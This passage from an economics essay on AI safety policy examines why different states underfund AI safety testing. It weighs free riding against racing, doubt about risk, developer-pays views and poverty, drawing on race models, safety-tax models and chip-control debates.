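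Governments have reasons to leave this research to others. They can wait for a foundation to produce a method, and they may not want to pay for a device that could expose their own data centres. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would shift much of the cost to chip companies by requiring location checks, and the companies can pass it on to customers around the world.

### Whether chip controls are a global good

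China's government argues that the United States stretches the concept of national security to hold back Chinese industry. It called the November rule a violation of understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. If China's argument is right, chip controls protect one country's lead, and an ally that declines to pay for them is not free riding on a global benefit.

Much in American policy supports this argument. BIS says its aims include "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". The November rule exempts qualifying American-owned companies in the five newly restricted countries, which gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones. The government also allows the sale of a restricted chip in return for a 25% tariff, so it is plainly weighing more than safety.

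The best reply is that controls make it easier to develop AI cautiously. Rhodium reports that Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls argue that AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors, and that the United States can slow its development for safety only if China slows down too. Controls also limit how many developers can train the most powerful models, which makes a reckless release less likely. People in Kenya or Brazil would benefit from both effects without paying for the controls.

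Whether other countries benefit depends on how the United States uses the time it gains. The November rule does not require American developers to slow down or test more. If they use the lead to move faster, the rest of the world faces a more intense race. Huang and others also argue that tighter controls will only speed up China's efforts to replace American chips, which would reduce Washington's influence over Chinese AI.

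Chip controls are therefore closer to a club good, as COCOM openly was. They may also benefit the rest of the world as a by-product, much like the shared part of a joint product. A treaty that set the same computing limit for every state, with checks that rivals could trust, would be much closer to a public good, but it would need China's consent. The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

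## Which states are likely to underprovide, and whether free riding is the cause

A state can bear a heavy cost for chip controls while spending almost nothing on testing models, so a prediction about which states will contribute too little must specify both the kind of state and the kind of work. Four groups of states face different incentives. The United States and China host the developers of the most advanced models. Canada, Norway and Australia are rich but host no such developer. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply machines or parts that AI chips depend on. Kenya, Brazil and most other countries mainly use AI made elsewhere. Britain falls between the first two groups because Google DeepMind is based in London, but British testers depend on American companies for many of the models they examine.

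### What each theory predicts

The table gives the burden that each theory expects. For chip suppliers it refers mainly to the cost of chip controls.

| Theory | Hosts of leading developers | Rich states without them | Chip suppliers | States that mainly use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure public good | Heaviest in the largest economy | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Nothing |
| Joint products | Heavy, because testing also serves their own industry | Moderate, for tests of systems they use | Light, because controls cost them sales | Light, mostly tests in their own languages |
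| Threat proximity | Unclear, since they are close to accidents but profit from speed | Heavy where hospitals and banks run on AI | Heavy, for the same reason | Light, rising as they adopt AI |
| Weakest link | No more than a careless rival host | Some, to strengthen weaker states | Light if a competitor keeps selling | Light for lack of money, which limits everyone |
| Best shot | One host pays for all | Nothing | Heavy only for a sole supplier | Nothing |
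| Do the theories disagree? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only about the reason |

Low spending by states that mainly use AI therefore favours no theory. The other three columns offer better tests.

Among host states, the pure public good model predicts that the largest economy will bear the heaviest burden. The American government's published burden is a small fraction of Britain's, which counts against the model unless secret budgets and company spending close the gap. The model also doesn't account for why Britain's published burden is about 200 times as heavy as India's, since their economies are almost the same size. Differences in income per head or in beliefs about the danger could explain this.

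The theories' predictions differ most for a rich state without AI developers. Norway's economy is about a sixtieth the size of America's, so the pure model predicts that it will leave the testing of widely sold AI models to others. The joint products model predicts that it will pay to test the systems its own ministries use, whatever the United States does.

Among chip suppliers, the answer depends on whether a competitor can take their sales. That risk is much greater for Japanese and American toolmakers than for ASML's sales of its most advanced machines.

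| Theory | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Pure public good | Rich states without developers keep raising their budgets while host states raise theirs |
| Joint products | States pay as readily for work they cannot use at home as for work they can |
| Threat proximity | States that run more public services on AI spend no more than similar states that run fewer |
| Weakest link | A supplier keeps its controls for years while a competitor takes its sales |
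| Best shot | Several governments pay for similar tools after a good free version exists |

Even a budget that fits the pure model exactly would not prove that a state was free riding, because a government can have other reasons to spend little.

### Doubt about the risk

A government that thinks advanced AI is fairly harmless will spend the same small amount on safety whatever other states spend, so its low budget is not free riding.

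Governments can also doubt the remedy. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers consider model evaluation an immature science. Small changes to a test's wording can change a model's score a lot, and nobody can foresee every way a model could do harm. A finance minister could accept all the warnings about AI and still conclude that testing improves safety too little to justify the money.

Better evidence should help with both kinds of doubt, if the tests are designed to persuade. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by the researcher Luca Righetti to start with a result that would convince a government, such as one from a randomised trial of whether novices could make a bioweapon with AI, and work backwards to a practical test. Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily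 dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may be no help to a novice who wants to make a weapon.

Governments' statements about the danger are weak evidence of what they believe. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which accepts that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, but signing required no spending. A government that wants others to pay also has a reason to understate the danger. How a government treats other countries' safety results is better evidence. A free rider wants those results, so its officials will ask for foreign test reports and early warnings, whereas a government that doubts the risk has little use for them.

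### How a race differs from free riding

A government may believe AI is dangerous and still hold back on safety work because it fears the work would let a rival get ahead. The table compares this motive with free riding for two states, in made-up units. Running a test costs a state 10 and is worth 6 to each state. Pausing development costs no money and makes both states safer, which is worth 2 to each. But a state that pauses alone loses 3 by falling behind, and its rival gains 3.

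| | Testing | Pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state acts | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one acts | −4 for it, 6 for the other | −1 for it, 5 for the other |
| Both act | 2 each | 4 each |

Both columns are prisoner's dilemmas, in which each state does better by not acting, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both acted. They need different remedies. A donor could solve the testing problem by paying half the cost of each test, because a state would then pay 5 for a test and gain 6. A grant towards expenses would not help with the pausing problem, because a state that pauses loses its position rather than money.

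*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the racing motive into a formula. State $i$ tries to maximise

$$m_i - \psi m_j$$

where $m_i$ is its own AI capability, $m_j$ is its rival's, and $\psi$, which is above zero, is how much it minds the rival's capability. Safety does not appear in the formula at all, which makes it an extreme case. If safety work slows capability, each state does as little of it as it can.

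### The "racing to the precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of such a race. Each of $n$ teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of precaution $s$ between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus $s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI succeeds, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

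Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it might have won anyway, with probability $1/n$, and in that case the cut has raised the chance of disaster by $\varepsilon$. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

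$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu$ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
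|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

No team in this model saves money by being careless. The only drawback of caution is a lower chance of winning, so in the first version teams with no enmity take full precautions. In the Olson–Zeckhauser model, by contrast, even allies with no enmity provide too little.

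The two models also predict opposite responses when the other side does more. With two teams, enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team settles on precautions of 0.5. If one team raised its precautions to 0.6, the other's best reply would be to raise its own to about 0.56, because it would now be more likely to win and so have more to lose from a disaster. In the pure public good example, a state cuts its own giving by 90p for each extra pound the other state gives.

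Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. The participants were individuals in a simplified game, so the result is better evidence about the logic of racing than about how governments behave.

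Publishing information can also have different effects in cost sharing and in a race. States that share a cost can hold one another to their promises more easily if everyone publishes what it is doing. In the precipice model, however, knowing who is ahead makes disaster more likely in every row of the table, so an institute that published each developer's capabilities could do harm. In a later model by Nicholas Emery-Xu and others, publishing capabilities reduced the risk unless the race was highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guaranteed victory.

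### The safety tax

Real states and companies face both problems at once, because safety costs them money as well as speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model with both. Each player buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which protects everyone. The extra cost of making an AI system safe, compared with an equivalent unsafe one, is the "safety tax". In the model, player $i$'s odds of avoiding a disaster are

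$$s_i = A_i X_{s,i}^{\alpha}\, p_i^{-\theta}, \qquad p_i = B_i X_{p,i}^{\beta}$$

where $X_{s,i}$ and $X_{p,i}$ are the computing power it spends on safety and on performance, $p_i$ is its performance, and $A_i$ and $B_i$ are its productivity at each. A high $\theta$ means that stronger systems are much harder to make safe.

Suppose that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both a half and that a player quadruples its spending on safety and on performance. If $\theta$ is 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster halve, so a 90% chance of avoiding one falls to about 82%. If $\theta$ is a half, the same 90% chance rises to about 93%. Cheaper computing power therefore raises the risk in the first case and lowers it in the second. A chip control that did nothing but raise prices would make the world safer only if performance gains tend to add more risk than safety spending removes.

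A large enough subsidy to one player makes a disaster very unlikely, because that player can be careful and still win comfortably. A small subsidy can do harm by making the race closer. Helping the more cautious player is reliably good only if that player is much more cautious than its rivals. A safety fund that gave a moderate amount of computing power to a country slightly more careful than its rivals could therefore increase the danger.

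### How much of the shortfall comes from racing

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the two causes in a model of three competing developers. Each developer bears only part of the danger its speed creates, a spillover like those in the public good models, and each also wants the prize for arriving first. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, developers get through this period in 18 months when they race and would take 69 months under a common rule.

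If racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If racing carries a 25% chance, it closes 69%. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the spillover is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, its share is 65% when the risk from racing is 75%, and 44% when the risk is 25%. Making every developer spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the 75% risk only to about 54%, whereas a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%.

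These numbers depend on the model's assumptions. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half of their computing power into capability research, so the contest accounts for any speed the other forces don't explain. The model also describes companies, and governments may not care about profit in the same way. But it suggests that a treaty that only raised safety budgets could miss a large part of the problem.

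A second model, from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), has two countries, one six months behind the other. If only the leader stops, the follower catches up in 12 months. If both pause, both gain, but each is tempted to advance in secret. An agreement can hold only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats would benefit sooner, and deterring it takes closer monitoring. In the worked example, the agreement can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling the cost makes any agreement impossible.

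Rich states without AI developers could therefore help to end the race by funding cheaper ways to check chips and data centres. Blomquist and colleagues suggest a similar role for "safety entrepreneurs", their term for advanced countries outside the main rivalries. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing would promote secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research.

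### The view that developers should pay

Some governments may spend little because they think the companies creating the risk should pay to reduce it. Environmental policy has a similar rule, the polluter-pays principle, which the OECD adopted in 1972. Arbel argues in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* that AI developers keep the rewards while society bears the risks, and proposes tax credits for safety research and penalties for companies that break the rules. Scholefield and colleagues report a related argument by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that developers should have to prove their systems are safe, instead of governments having to prove the systems are dangerous.

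New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and requires large developers to fund it through proportional charges. They must also send it summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message as "police yourselves". In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards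 in place by the end of January. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Unlike a government grant, a levy on developers can draw money from other countries without a treaty, because companies pass some of it on in their prices, so customers in Brazil and Japan help to pay for the testing. But a company can threaten to move to a country with lighter rules. Kenya could hardly make a Californian company pay for a testing office in Nairobi, though the EU probably could, because its market is too large to abandon. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also prefer a lenient one, which is a good reason to have the money pass through a public body, as in New York.

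The developer-pays view explains a low public budget only where someone makes the developers pay. If a government accepts the principle but does not enforce it, other countries receive as little as they would from a free rider.

### Poverty and common but differentiated responsibilities

Some states cannot afford to contribute. If a country with a GDP of $10 billion contributed the same share of GDP as Britain, it would have about $200,000 a year, enough for one or two engineers and very little computing power. Testing is useful only above a minimum size, so asking every country for the same share of GDP would produce many offices too small to do it.

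Poorer countries also have a moral argument, which starts from the climate convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Suppose the flood threatening the ten farms came from a dam that one farm had built upstream to run its mill. The other nine would benefit if the owner strengthened the dam, but it would be odd to call them free riders for not sharing the cost. They had no say in building it, the owner keeps most of the profit, and strengthening it would only reduce a danger that the dam created.

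On this view, a few companies and their home governments are creating the danger from advanced AI, so a country such as Kenya owes them nothing for reducing it. Climate negotiators made the same argument about emissions. Blomquist and colleagues quote an estimate that rich countries have used more than three times their fair share of the atmosphere, while the poorest tenth of the world's people have produced less than 1% of carbon dioxide emissions. Development of the most advanced AI models is even more concentrated than emissions.

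Poor countries still have responsibilities under this argument. Every state should report serious incidents and stop its own companies from acting recklessly, but not every state has to help pay for AI safety.

The best objection is that poor countries gain from AI too. A clinic in Nairobi that uses an American model shares in the benefits as well as the risk, so Kenya's government might fairly pay something. That supports a small contribution that rises with a country's use of AI, rather than an equal share of GDP.

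In practice, it is hard to decide which states belong in which category. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits only for a fixed list of richer countries. China was not on the list, and within about a decade it had become the world's largest emitter. The United States never ratified the protocol, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country set its own target. China would also be hard to classify for AI, because it calls itself a developing country but hosts some of the leading developers. The World Internet Conference report, written mostly by Chinese institutions, would divide responsibility by level of development, which would reduce China's share, and by technological capacity, which would increase it. A rule based on where developers train the most powerful models would go out of date less easily than a fixed list.

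The principle also leaves it unclear whether rich states without developers should pay. They would have to contribute under a rule based on ability to pay, but not under one based on responsibility, because they did little to create the danger.

### Remedies, and how to tell the causes apart

| Reason for low spending | Remedy | Pattern that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Matching, negotiated shares or thresholds | Spending falls when others spend more and rises when they stop, and the state still asks for their results |
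| Doubt about the risk | Evidence that the government trusts | Spending follows new findings, whatever other states pay |
| Fear of losing a race | A verified limit on all the rivals | Spending rises when a rival's does, and work that would delay a release suffers most |
| Belief that developers should pay | A compulsory levy or legal duty | Public spending is low, but companies pay and the state enforces it |
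| Poverty | Grants, training and shared institutes | Spending is low on most public services, and outside money adds to it |

A remedy that doesn't fit the cause of underprovision can waste money or do harm. Matching grants would do little to raise contributions from a state that fears its rival. Better evidence of danger might make a free rider more confident that other states will deal with it. A verified pause would be irrelevant to a state that trains no advanced models.

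Some comparisons cannot separate free riding from racing. Both suggest that China would bear a lighter burden than the United States, free riding because China has the smaller economy and racing because it is behind. If a state's safety spending rises when a rival's does, both governments may only be responding to the same alarming news. Looking at the type of work would help, because a free rider cuts back on tests that others can run for it, while a racing state may fund plenty of tests and still refuse to delay a release even if they find problems.

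Racing and reliance on companies seem to explain underprovision by the United States better than free riding does. US officials describe AI safety work in terms of lasting dominance, and the September accord leaves the auditing to the developers. The racing explanation would be much weaker if China verifiably slowed down and American spending on safety did not change.

Chip suppliers seem reluctant to adopt controls mainly because they fear losing sales to competitors, which is closer to a race than to free riding. The remedy is for all suppliers to adopt the controls together, with compensation for those that lose most. If the Dutch government still refused when its competitors were bound by the same rules and it was fully compensated, the likelier reason would be doubt about the purpose of the controls.

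Free riding is most plausible for rich states without developers. They have the money to fund testing and no lead in AI to lose, and they can use much of what British and American testers publish. The order that stopped the American centre's public reports in June 2026 offers a partial test. If Canada, Australia and similar countries had been relying on those reports, their next budgets should include more money for testing. But they could also turn to British results instead, so an unchanged budget would be only weak evidence against free riding.

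For countries that mainly use AI, lack of money and a reasonable sense of unfairness are enough to explain low spending, without any free riding. A pooled fund could check this by paying for a few testers in Kenya for several years. If Kenya's own spending on testing held steady or grew, lack of money was the obstacle. If it fell by about as much as the fund provided, the government was leaving the cost to others.
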